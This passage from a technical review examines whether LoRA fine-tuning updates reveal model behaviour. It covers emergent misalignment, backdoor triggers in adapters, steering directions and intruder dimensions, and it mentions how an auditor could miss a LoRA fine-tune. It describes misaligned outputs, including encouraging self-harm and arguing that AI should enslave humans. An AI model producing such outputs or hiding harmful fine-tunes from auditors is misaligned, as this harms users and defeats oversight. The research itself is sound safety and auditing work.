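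The read directions also depended on details of the training data. In another early run, all the backdoors used the same sentence template, and the read direction often reflected the payload instead of the trigger. The reader wrote about volcanoes when the trigger was "lighthouse", and it recovered only 5 of 16 triggers. Giving each trigger sentences about its own subject fixed most of this, but 20% of the MAEM's passages for the word-trigger adapters' read directions still named the payload. Ordinary fine-tuning data isn't designed this way, so a read direction trained on it will probably mix what activates the adapter with what the adapter makes the model write.

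## Emergent misalignment as a test: does the direction explain the behaviour?

The fourth premise is that what a reader finds in an update explains the model's new behaviour. The most studied test case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful examples also misbehaves on unrelated subjects. A single rank-one adapter can cause it, and researchers have separately found a direction in the model's activations that controls it. The adapter's write direction is almost at right angles to this activation direction, although we would expect the two to be similar if reading the write direction explained the behaviour.

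### Shrinking the cause to one adapter

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models then encouraged users to harm themselves, made sexist claims and argued that AI should enslave humans. Experts the researchers surveyed before publication had not expected this.

Emergent misalignment was hard to study at first because even the worst affected open-weight model, a Qwen coding model, gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones a third of the time. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced clearer cases by training models on harmful replies to innocent requests about medicine, finance or extreme sports. They asked each model eight open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer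 counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and 99% were coherent.

Next they made the change to the model as small as they could, since a smaller change should be easier to analyse. They put one rank-one adapter on the MLP down-projection of layer 24 in Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers. This adapter writes directly to the residual stream, and has 13,824 numbers in its read vector a and 5,120 in its write vector b. With a raised learning rate and scaling factor, training it on the sports data made 9.5% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with 16% for the medical data and 21.5% for the financial data.

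Low rank isn't what causes emergent misalignment in general, since Turner and colleagues also found up to 36% misalignment after full fine-tuning of the same model. They had considered LoRA as a possible cause because restricting a change to a few directions might push a model towards a broad solution. However, Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found one case that appeared only under low-rank LoRA.

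### A direction that controls the behaviour

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the model's activations instead of the adapter's weights. They ran an emergently misaligned Qwen2.5-14B on sets of aligned and misaligned answers, averaged the residual stream over the answer tokens in each set, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave one "mean-diff" direction for each layer.

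Adding the direction to the original chat model at any single layer from 12 to 31 made it misbehave. Adding it at a middle layer made up to 50% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with 18.8% for the fine-tuned model that the direction came from.

They also tested removing the direction. If d is a mean-diff direction scaled to length 1, ablation replaces the residual stream h with h − (d·h)d, which removes the component along d. The directions in these tests came from a model with nine rank-one adapters, trained on the medical data.

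| Model | Directions removed | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine rank-one adapters, medical data | Each layer's own | 11.25% | 0% |
| Nine rank-one adapters, medical data | A single one | 11.25% | 1% |
| 336 rank-32 adapters, sports data | A single one | 20.2% | 4.5% |

The last row is the most impressive, because the direction came from a model with different training data, far fewer adapters and a lower rank. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) reports a related result, using sparse autoencoders to compare activations before and after fine-tuning and finding a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controls the behaviour.

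However, the transfer depends on the training data being similar. Turner and colleagues' three datasets all consist of people asking for advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted directions from Olmo models trained on a wider range of data. The medical and financial directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions averaged −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%. An auditor who removed one model's "misalignment direction" from another could therefore make the second model more misaligned.

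The direction also doesn't reliably predict when a model will misbehave. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question can change how harmful the answer is. Li, Dai and colleagues checked whether answers became more harmful as the activations moved along the misalignment direction. The correlations for three models were 0.69, 0.34 and −0.06.

A measure that ignores the adapter predicted fairly well how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers would be across different questions. Answers tended to be more harmful when the question was closer to the training prompts in the original model's activations. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, but it was calculated on averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which makes the relationship look tighter than it is for single questions.

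### A cosine similarity of 0.04

The rank-one adapter's b vector and the mean-diff direction at the same layer can each make the model misbehave, but Soligo and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only 0.04 between the two.

In a space of 5,120 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.014 in absolute value, so 0.04 is a little more than we would expect by chance. But if an auditor compared b with 10,000 random directions, about 40 of them would match it at least this well. Someone who tried to identify b by looking it up in a library of known directions would miss the misalignment direction, even though it controls the behaviour the adapter produces.

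Soligo and colleagues offer two explanations, with some evidence for each. The first is that both vectors contain the same relevant direction along with a lot of noise. To test this, they removed the mean-diff direction from b, which reduced misalignment by 30%. Removing it from the whole residual stream at the same layer reduced misalignment by 76%.

The 30% is surprisingly large given how little they removed. At a cosine of 0.04, the mean-diff direction accounts for 0.04² = 0.16% of b's squared length. If so small a component carries nearly a third of the effect, a component's length is a poor guide to its importance. The other 70% of the misalignment would then come from the rest of b, which the mean-diff direction doesn't describe.

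This model has only one adapter, so everything else in the stream at layer 24 comes from the frozen weights. Removing d from the stream removes both b's small component along d and whatever the original model wrote along d while processing the text so far. The extra drop from 30% to 76% must come from removing the original model's contribution. Much of the ablation's success therefore comes from disabling something the original model already does, so it isn't good evidence that the adapter works by writing d.

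The second explanation is that the two vectors differ but have similar effects in later layers. Suppose a later layer responds only to the sum of two coordinates. It would respond identically to the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), even though they are at right angles. When Soligo and colleagues steered the model with b and with the mean-diff direction separately, the resulting changes in later activations reached a cosine similarity of 0.42, significantly higher than random vectors give.

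This is suggestive, but any two interventions that make a model give similar answers must converge somewhere before the output. To explain how b produces misalignment, we would need to know which later components make them converge, and the figure doesn't show that.

There may be a simpler reason for the mismatch, which has to do with how the mean-diff direction is made. In a model with a single adapter, the stream just after it is

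h = h₀ + sb

where h₀ is what the frozen weights produce from the text and s is the adapter's activation at that token. Subtracting the average over aligned answers from the average over misaligned ones gives

mean-diff = (difference in average h₀) + (difference in average s) × b

If the adapter adds roughly the same vector everywhere, s has the same average for both sets of answers and b cancels out, leaving only the difference between the frozen model's representations of harmful and harmless text. With more adapters the algebra is more complicated, but a constant contribution still cancels at the layer where it enters. A mean-diff direction can therefore be nearly unrelated to b even when b is the sole cause of the behaviour.

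Subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same text at layer 24 instead gives sb, which has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 or −1 with b. The 0.04 therefore partly reflects the choice of comparison. It shows that we can't determine what a write direction does by checking which known direction it resembles, but it doesn't show that b is uninterpretable. Wang, Engels and colleagues' five dissimilar steering vectors for a single function illustrate the same problem.

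### Sorting nine adapters by what activates them

Soligo and colleagues had more success with the read directions. They describe each rank-one adapter as an "if-then" rule, where a determines when the adapter is active and b determines its effect. Because their training data was medical, they wondered whether any of the nine adapters in the medical model had learned an "if medical" condition.

The researchers collected aligned and misaligned answers on medical and non-medical subjects, and trained simple classifiers to tell the groups apart from the nine activations alone. Every classifier was right more than 60% of the time. The best, which separated aligned from misaligned medical answers, reached 69%. Guessing would give 50%, so the activations carry only a little information about which group an answer belongs to.

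The division between adapters was clearer when Soligo and colleagues kept only the tokens that contributed most to the difference between the fine-tuned and original models. Two adapters accounted for nearly all of the separation between medical and non-medical misalignment. Six others separated misaligned from aligned answers on non-medical subjects. The researchers concluded that the first two produce specifically medical misalignment and the other six produce general misalignment, and they report that steering with subsets of the adapters supported this.

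This is a better explanation than the single adapter allows, because it identifies what different adapters do, and interventions support the labels. But the labels depend on the groups being compared. No one tested whether one of the six "general" adapters specialises in another subject, such as financial advice, and a classifier trained on medical and non-medical answers would not reveal it.

Soligo and colleagues tried to find directions for particular kinds of misalignment. A direction extracted from answers about gender made the model sexist in all its misaligned responses. However, the topic directions had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general misalignment direction. They caution that the gender vector may just be general misalignment added to the concept of gender, so calling it a "sexism vector" could overstate how specific it is.

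### The turn in the write direction

The adapter might also explain when the behaviour appears. Turner and colleagues found that b rotates sharply at one point in training. They linked this change, which they called a phase transition, to the onset of misalignment. If they were right, someone could detect that onset by tracking b during training, without asking the model any questions.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe the measurement. Take b at training step t, five steps earlier and five steps later, and compute the cosine similarity between

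bₜ₋₅ − bₜ and bₜ₊₅ − bₜ

If b is moving in a straight line, these point in opposite directions and the result is −1. If b turns through a right angle at step t, the result is 0, and if it doubles back, the result is 1. Random jitter also gives values near 0, because independent steps in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. A rise from −1 to 0 can therefore mean either that b has turned or that it has nearly stopped moving and only noise is left. Rao and colleagues discard steps where b has moved too little, which helps distinguish the two cases.

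The strongest challenge to the link with misalignment comes from a workshop paper by Isayama, Ramirez and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment as a Distributional Phase Transition in Rank-1 LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026). According to Masiak and colleagues, it shows that the same rotation appears when the training data is benign. The rotation might still mark when an adapter starts to learn its task, whatever the task is. But a monitor that flagged every rotation of b would also flag harmless fine-tuning.

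The way LoRA trains gives some reason to expect this. Once b has grown enough for the read vector a to start moving, a changes which tokens contribute to b's updates, and b may then change direction. This mechanism doesn't depend on the data being harmful. It would also explain why the same group saw no transition when they trained a plain steering vector, which has no a to learn, on bad medical advice. They attribute the difference to "multi-component learning", which seems to be the same idea.

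Rao and colleagues repeated the rank-one experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with financial advice, training on bad advice, then good, then bad again. The measure spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match the misalignment scores. In the later phases, the measure rose and fell repeatedly under both good and bad advice.

Their evidence is less clear-cut than this suggests. The spike comes from the single-adapter run, but they compare it with misalignment scores from a run with adapters throughout the model. In their first experiments, the third phase also failed to misalign the model again, because the good answers were longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, the second round of bad advice misaligned the model too. If the later curves come from the unmatched runs, the missing spike in the third phase is what Turner and colleagues would predict. The result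 on benign data is a more serious problem for them.

### Why training prefers the general solution

A complete account of what b does would not explain why training on bad medical advice produces a broadly harmful model rather than one that only gives bad medical advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied this question by forcing a model to learn only the narrow behaviour and comparing it with the broadly harmful model.

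Mixing good advice on other subjects into the training data didn't confine the misalignment to medicine. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the group's earlier post on these experiments, reports that models became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad. When the mixture did remove the general misalignment, the model rarely gave bad medical advice either. Penalising any change in the model's predictions outside medicine worked better. The penalty used KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

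The researchers trained a narrow and a general version of each of a steering vector, a rank-one adapter and a rank-32 adapter, all at layer 24. In every pair, the general version reached a lower loss on the medical training data with parameters of smaller overall magnitude. Its loss also rose more slowly when the researchers added noise to the parameters. When they removed the penalty from a narrow version and kept training, it turned into the general one.

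Surprisingly, a generally harmful model is better at giving bad medical advice than one trained to do only that. In a discussion below the post, one of its authors suggested that this is because the narrow model needs an "if medical" gate, and the gate's mistakes greatly increase the training loss. For example, if the general model always gives the right token a probability of 0.5, its average loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. If the narrow model gives the right token 0.7 in nine cases out of ten, but only 0.01 in the tenth because its gate fails to open, its average probability is higher, at 0.63, but so is its average loss, at 0.78.

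A commenter objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, so the gate should rarely fail. The steering vectors raise another difficulty, because a fixed vector has no gate, yet the group trained one that misbehaved only on medical questions. The condition must have been somewhere in the frozen model, as in the Risk Backdoor experiment, so someone who inspected only the vector could not see it.

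The preference for the general solution seems real, even if the gate doesn't cause it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one dataset, and none gave better general alignment without a higher training loss. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) offer a different account. They argue that models store many features along overlapping directions, so strengthening one feature also strengthens harmful ones close to it. Both accounts attribute the breadth of the misbehaviour to how the original model represents harm. If either is right, examining the adapter alone could not have revealed this cause.

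### Controlling the behaviour without explaining its onset

If the misalignment direction explained how models become misaligned, blocking it during training should prevent the problem. Drake and Eberstadt tested this while fully fine-tuning a Qwen model on bad medical advice. Steering the model away from the direction throughout training raised misalignment in all three repetitions, from about 24% to about 50%, while steering along random directions did not raise it. But removing the same kind of direction from a finished model reduced misalignment from 21% to 10%.

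One possible reason is that training compensates for the steering. If steering keeps pushing the activations one way, the weights may learn to push harder the other way, and the excess would show once the steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt instead suggest that with openly harmful data, the direction is only one part of a solution spread across the model. In either case, knowing which direction controls the finished model was not enough to stop training from producing the behaviour.

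The onset remains unexplained because the one signal that seemed to mark it also appears in harmless training. The behaviour is partly explained. Researchers can turn it on and off in models trained on similar data, and can say why training favours the broad version once the original model has an efficient way to represent general harm. They still can't say why the original model has one, or trace the steps from b to a harmful answer.

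For the fourth premise, where these explanations came from matters as much as how good they are. Comparing activations on harmful and harmless answers produced the direction that gives the best control, and that method works on any fine-tuned model, with or without LoRA. The small adapter did make the experiments much cleaner, and its nine activations roughly showed which parts of it did what. But the write direction, which should be the easiest part of a rank-one update to read, was not enough on its own to show that the model had become misaligned.

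## Intruder dimensions: new singular vectors in LoRA-tuned weights

The fifth premise is that findings about a LoRA update also hold for the full fine-tune it stands in for. The best-known evidence against this comes from *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, in which Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues compared models that scored similarly after tuning with each method. The researchers often found strong new singular vectors, which they named intruder dimensions, in the LoRA-tuned matrices but almost none in the fully fine-tuned ones.

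Later work has confirmed this contrast and explained much of it, and has also found LoRA adapters that produce no intruders. Whether intruders appear depends on how strong and how concentrated the update is, and on the model being tuned.

### How to find an intruder

So far we have mostly used the SVD to take ΔW apart. The test for intruders applies it to the whole weight matrix, before and after fine-tuning:

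1. Compute the SVD of the original matrix W₀ and of the fine-tuned matrix W₀ + ΔW.
2. Take the ten strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each of these and every output direction of W₀, ignoring signs.
4. Count a direction as an intruder if its largest cosine is below a threshold ε, such as 0.5.

The total for a model is the sum over its matrices. The ten and the 0.5 are arbitrary, but the contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning remained when Shuttleworth and colleagues varied them.

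A direction is "new" if it is far from every one of the original matrix's output directions, even if the original matrix could already produce it. A 4,096-wide matrix has 4,096 output directions at right angles to one another, so every output vector is a combination of them. The squares of a vector's cosines with these directions must add up to 1. If the vector overlaps equally with all of them, each squared cosine is 1/4,096 and each cosine is 1/64, or about 0.016. A random direction overlaps less evenly, but its largest cosine is still typically only about 0.06.

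Almost any direction would pass the cosine test, then, and the harder condition is having a singular value among the ten largest. Shuttleworth and colleagues illustrate this by adding a random rank-one matrix to W₀. If that matrix's singular value is larger than any of W₀'s, the top singular vector of the sum is the added direction or one close to it. In real training, the intruder's singular value grows gradually, moving it up the ranking while its direction keeps changing.

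### LoRA and full fine-tuning at similar scores

Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64. The two methods scored similarly. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, full fine-tuning reached 87.5% and rank-one LoRA 86.8%. They also examined released Llama models with 7 billion weights, trained on instructions, maths or code. Many of these models came from Biderman and colleagues.

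LoRA-tuned Llama-2 had intruder dimensions at ranks up to 256, and RoBERTa had them consistently at ranks up to 16. The fully fine-tuned models almost never had any in their top ten directions, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9, which makes it much easier for a direction to count as an intruder. At rank 2,048, the Llama-2 maths adapter also had no intruders and closely resembled full fine-tuning.

The number of intruder dimensions depends on α as well as rank. High-rank RoBERTa adapters had few or none with α set to 2r, but many with α fixed at 8. RoBERTa-base is 768 wide, so a rank-768 adapter can make full-rank updates to most of its weight matrices. With α at 8, training still produced updates with an effective rank below 100, compared with more than 400 for full fine-tuning.

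Higher learning rates also produced more intruders. Freezing A and training only B produced far fewer, perhaps because multiplying two trained matrices amplifies directions that are strong in both.

The models trained on Magicoder, a set of coding instructions, were the one exception to this contrast. When Shuttleworth and colleagues looked beyond the top ten directions in these models, full fine-tuning had about as many new directions as LoRA. They suggest that moving from ordinary language to code requires an unusually large change.

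### Weakening the intruders

Fine-tuning often makes a model worse at things it could already do, which researchers call forgetting. In the RoBERTa runs at different learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on text like the pre-training data. For Llama-2 the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with task accuracy in either model.

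More training and higher learning rates could increase both intruders and forgetting without one causing the other. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore changed the strength of the top intruder in each matrix after training:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here u and v are the intruder's output and input directions, and σ is its singular value. Setting λ to 1 leaves the matrix unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. The table gives some of the results, with changes in accuracy relative to the fine-tuned model's score and changes in forgetting relative to the forgetting that fine-tuning caused.

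| Model and task | Rank | λ | Task accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, QQP | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1 | 0.5 | −2.7% | −13.7% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1 | 0.1 | −18.7% | −13.3% |
| Llama-2, maths | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama-2, maths | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Llama-2, code | 16 | 0.5 | −0.6% | −24.4% |

Weakening the intruders slightly usually has almost no effect on task performance and reverses a good deal of forgetting. Nearly removing them can hurt performance considerably at low rank, as expected, because at rank one the intruder contains most of the update. The intruders are therefore useful for the task but stronger than necessary. *Spectral Surgery* (2026) similarly describes trained adapters as having directions that suit the task but strengths that can be inefficient or even harmful.

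As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened an old singular vector next to the intruder in the ranking. This increased forgetting and hurt task performance more than weakening the intruder did. The control rules out the possibility that weakening any strong direction helps, but the model learned its old directions in pre-training, so it predictably needs them. A more demanding control would shrink all of ΔW by a comparable amount.

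That simple remedy works well even on fully fine-tuned models, which rarely have intruders. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) compared ways of repairing 14 such models. Moving the weights part of the way back to the original recovered 76% of the lost performance on average and kept 97.5% of the accuracy on the new task. The paper's own method, which deletes the weak singular components of ΔW and keeps the strong ones, recovered 81% and kept 97.3%. It also preserved more of the incidental improvements that fine-tuning had made on other tasks. Much of the damage in those models came from the many weak directions, so intruders are at most one cause of forgetting.

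### Intruders that accumulate

The damage builds up when a model learns one task after another. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next, and found that every task added new intruder dimensions. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster in the LoRA models than in the fully fine-tuned model, and it fell fastest at the lowest ranks, which had the most intruder dimensions. After a single task, however, LoRA models had usually forgotten less than fully fine-tuned ones.

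Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, saw a similar decline in GPT-2 Large. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. After LoRA training on medical text, the model's perplexity on that text fell by 9.8%. After training on seven more kinds of text, its perplexity on medical text was 22.6% higher than before any fine-tuning.

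### A threshold for each matrix

The random-vector example suggests that an update produces an intruder once it is stronger than W₀'s largest singular value. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, show that this rule is too strict and derive a better one:

s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

- **s** multiplies the whole adapter. At s = 1 the adapter has its trained strength, and at s = 2 it has twice that.
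- **s\*** is the value of s at which the first intruder should appear.
- **γ** is LoRA's scaling factor, normally α/r.
- **σ₁(BA)** is the largest singular value of BA, so γσ₁(BA) is the strength of the update's strongest direction.
- **θ̄** is the strength that a randomly placed direction needs in order to stand out from this particular W₀.

If θ̄ is 6, γ is 2 and σ₁(BA) is 1.5, then s* is 2, and the adapter would have to be twice as strong to produce an intruder. If σ₁(BA) is 4 instead, s* is 0.75, and the adapter already produces one.

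The value of θ̄ depends only on W₀'s singular values σᵢ. For a square matrix, it is

θ̄ = 1/φ(z₀), where φ(z) is the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) over all i

and z₀ is a point just above the largest singular value. Old singular values close to the top make φ large and θ̄ small. When many old directions are nearly tied for first place, even a modest addition can combine with them and rise above them all.

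For a large square matrix of random numbers, scaled so that its largest singular value is 2, the threshold θ̄ is 1. An addition of strength 0.9 leaves the leading singular vectors almost unchanged. An addition of strength 2 creates a new leading singular value of 2.5, whose output direction has a cosine of 0.87 with the one we added. The simpler rule would have wrongly put the threshold at 2.

Xie and Alanwar fitted nothing to the data, but they had to choose z₀, and the choice matters somewhat because φ grows without limit as z approaches the largest singular value. When they moved z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above that value, the median θ̄ changed by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in five of their seven base models.

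### Concentrated and dispersed updates

An update of a given norm can fall above or below the threshold, depending on how many directions it is spread over. An update with a norm of 4 has strength 4 if it has only one direction. If it is spread equally over 64 directions, it has strength 4/√64 = 0.5 in each. In the random matrix above, where the threshold is 1, only the one-direction update would produce an intruder.

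Xie and Alanwar tested this on about 24 matrices from a Qwen model by adding artificial updates of equal norm. Updates along a single random direction produced intruders in every matrix, at almost exactly the predicted strength. Updates spread over 16 random directions had to be three times as strong to produce intruders, while the simple calculation suggests four times. Updates along the original matrix's leading directions never produced intruders, whether concentrated or spread out, because they only strengthened existing directions.

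Xie and Alanwar also fully fine-tuned a Qwen and a Llama model. The updates were spread over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. The strongest new direction typically had only 0.5% of the strength needed to become an intruder in Qwen, and 0.8% in Llama. They conclude that this spread explains why full fine-tuning produces no intruders.

The number of directions in the update can't be the whole explanation. Spreading an update over 345 directions makes its strongest direction at most √345, or about 19, times weaker than if one direction held everything. Packing the whole Llama update into one direction would still bring it to only about 15% of the threshold, unless much of the update lay along W₀'s leading directions, which the 0.8% figure leaves out. Full fine-tuning must also make smaller changes than LoRA, or changes that follow the original matrix more closely.

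### How well the law predicts

Xie and Alanwar tested the law on 18 adapters of ranks 16 and 256, trained on seven base models. For each adapted matrix, they multiplied the update by 25 values of s and recorded the smallest that produced an intruder, which took 9,840 scans in total. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82% of the matrices.

Two simpler methods did nearly as well or better on that measure:

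- Giving every matrix in an adapter the same threshold, the median of the measured ones, was right within a factor of two 83% of the time. This requires making the measurements first, so it isn't a usable prediction, but it shows that the thresholds within an adapter are close together.
- Using W₀'s largest singular value in place of θ̄ was right 71% of the time. It also ranked the matrices slightly better, with a correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.66 for the law.

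The 82% is therefore not strong evidence for the law. The law's predictions of which matrices would have intruders at the trained strength are more impressive, with an average AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The basic version's main weakness is that a few unusually large singular values in W₀ can push the estimate too high, because a new direction only has to reach the top ten, not pass those outliers. Ignoring the outliers gives an estimate that is somewhat too low. The geometric mean of the two estimates was within a factor of two for 98% of matrices. Xie and Alanwar chose this combination after seeing the results for their own adapters, but on six adapters trained by other people, that share was 99.7%.

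Real intruders appeared at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than the basic law predicts. Xie and Alanwar closed much of this gap by using the adapter's actual directions instead of assuming random ones, and by allowing any of those directions, not just the strongest, to become the first intruder.

### Where forgetting begins

For a Llama adapter of rank 256 trained on maths, the median measured threshold was 1.74. Xie and Alanwar scaled the whole adapter up and down and measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles:

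| Adapter strength s | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6.3 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 15,562 |

At its trained strength, the adapter is below the median threshold and does little harm. At s = 2 it is above the threshold and perplexity nearly doubles, and at s = 4 the model is useless. Over the same range, perplexity with a rank-16 Qwen adapter, whose median threshold is 3.80, rose only from 6.6 to 7.8.

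Any update will wreck a model if we multiply it by a large enough number, but the threshold helps predict how large. Across 16 adapters, the median threshold had a correlation of 0.86 with the strength at which perplexity passed 1.5 times its original value.

Xie and Alanwar also tested whether the location of the change matters, not just its size. Using a rank-256 Mistral adapter, they strengthened either only the matrices predicted to be above threshold or only those below it, adding the same total norm in both cases. Perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 in the first case and to 39 in the second. This is better evidence than the earlier weakening experiment because it separates the effect of intruders from that of the update's overall size. But the difference was much smaller in the other two models. Perplexity rose by 4.2 and 2.7 for Qwen, and the ratio between the two increases was also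 about 1.5 for Llama. The matrices on either side of the threshold may also differ in other ways that make some of them more fragile.

### From no intruders to 91%

The table shows how many of the adapted matrices had an intruder when Xie and Alanwar trained rank-256 adapters with the same basic recipe and used them at their trained strength.

| Base model | Matrices with an intruder |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0% |
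| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 8–17% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 19% |
| Mamba-2.8b | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 91% |

Intruders also appear in Mamba, which processes text without attention, so they aren't specific to transformers. Whether they appear depends heavily on the spectrum of the original weights, which determines how strong an update has to be to stand out.

Intruder dimensions also depend on training settings that have little to do with what the model learns. Halving the learning rate for Mistral reduced the share of matrices with intruders from 91% to 27%. Accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems was 68.8%, compared with 64.6% at the original rate. That difference may be noise, but accuracy was no worse, so most of Mistral's intruders were evidently unnecessary for the maths. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 1.12 at the lower rate, compared with 4.71 at the original rate.

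Finding many intruders therefore suggests that a model was tuned with LoRA, but an auditor who finds none can't tell whether it was tuned with LoRA or fully fine-tuned. Someone who wants a LoRA adapter to look more like a full fine-tune can reduce this difference by using a lower learning rate or a smaller scaling factor.

### Single vectors or subspaces

Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, object to comparing singular vectors one at a time. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with the weights that connect to them, changes the singular vectors but not what the network does. In one of their examples, after two hidden units are swapped, none of the new output directions has a cosine above 0.74 with any of the old ones.

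The mathematics is right, but fine-tuning starts from W₀, so there is no reason to expect it to shuffle the hidden units. A more practical problem is that a small change can mix old directions whose singular values are nearly equal. If a new direction is an equal mixture of five old ones, its cosine with each is 1/√5, or about 0.45. With ε at 0.5, it counts as an intruder even though it lies entirely in the span of the old five.

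This might matter for full fine-tuning too. *ISO* (2026) compared each new singular vector with the old one at the same place in the ranking, and found that many pairs were nearly orthogonal after supervised fine-tuning. Some of these may only be vectors with nearly equal singular values that swapped places. Shuttleworth and colleagues' test accounts for swaps, because it compares each new vector with all the old ones, but it doesn't account for new vectors that are mixtures of old ones.

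Wang, Gu and Huang propose comparing a new direction with the subspace spanned by W₀'s leading output directions, keeping enough of them to account for nearly all of the sum of W₀'s squared singular values. They count the new direction as an intruder if almost none of it lies in that subspace. This is an improvement because an equal mixture of five leading directions no longer counts as an intruder.

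But the new definition has problems of its own:

- It doesn't solve the problem of reordering, because rearranging the units that a matrix writes to also moves the subspace. In their two-unit example, one direction holds 99.6% of the squared strength. With a 99% cut-off the subspace is just that direction, and the comparison again gives 0.74.
- The subspace is very large. In the models they examined, about two thirds of the directions held 99% of the squared strength. A random vector has about two thirds of its squared length in such a subspace, so the definition would miss the standard kind of intruder.
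- They apply the cut-off to W₀ but not to the fine-tuned matrix. Taken literally, the definition finds intruders among the weakest directions of a matrix that nobody has changed.

A much smaller subspace would work better. If we kept the top 100 directions of a 4,096-wide matrix, a random vector would have about 2.4% of its squared length in their span, while a mixture of five of those directions would have all of it. But an old direction that rose from 500th place to the top would wrongly count as new.

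Some version of the subspace idea is still useful. When Wang, Gu and Huang removed the part of each LoRA update outside the subspace, the models often recovered some of their lost performance on other tasks. As in the weakening experiment, though, the removal also made each update smaller, which may account for some of the recovery. Wang, Gu and Huang also found that the number of intruders in a layer and the amount of the update outside the subspace did not always rise and fall together, so counting intruders can miss a large change.

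Yao and colleagues go further and argue that forgetting depends on whether an update leaves the column span of W₀, the set of all outputs W₀ can produce. But a square matrix of full rank can produce every output, so no update can leave its span. Xie and Alanwar add that arguments of this kind can't be used to distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning.

### What an intruder reveals about an update

The intruder test identifies the matrices in which the update is strong enough to displace the original matrix's leading directions. It isn't needed to detect that a matrix has changed, since anyone who can run it can also compute ΔW directly. The test can help locate forgetting, and Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest preferring the model with fewer intruders when two models have equal scores.

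An intruder dimension is much less useful for finding out what the update does, because it is a singular vector of W₀ + ΔW and so mixes the update with the old weights. In the random matrix with a threshold of 1, an update of strength 1.1 is just strong enough to create a new leading direction, but that direction has a cosine of only 0.42 with the update's own direction. The singular vectors of ΔW are a better starting point for interpreting the update.

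The test also compares only output directions. If a rank-one adapter detects a secret trigger and responds by writing along one of W₀'s leading output directions, the test would find no intruder, even though the adapter's read direction may be completely new and may be the most important thing about it.

An intruder's strength doesn't show how much it matters to the new behaviour, since several models kept their full task accuracy after losing 30% of that strength. An intruder's presence doesn't show that the model has learned something either, because a random vector also produces one. A rank-one adapter that makes a model write recipes and another that makes it write threats can produce intruders of the same strength in the same matrix, and the test would not show which was which.

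## Equal benchmark scores and unequal models

Intruder dimensions are differences between weights, but models with different weights can behave identically. Whether a LoRA model can stand in for a full fine-tune therefore depends on what a researcher wants to learn from it. Two fine-tuned models can be equivalent in several senses:

- **Score:** they do equally well on a test of the task.
- **Outputs:** they give the same answers to the same prompts.
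- **Retained abilities:** they are still equally good at everything else the original model could do.
- **Features:** they rely on the same properties of the input.
- **Weights:** their matrices are the same.

Equal benchmark scores don't guarantee any of the other similarities on the list, although identical weights guarantee all of them. Two models that each score 80% can disagree on 40% of the questions if they miss entirely different ones. Even if they agree on every question, one may have become much worse at something the test doesn't cover. Two spam filters could be equally accurate while one relies on the sender's address and the other on the wording, and the difference would go unnoticed until a spammer changed address.

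### When the scores match

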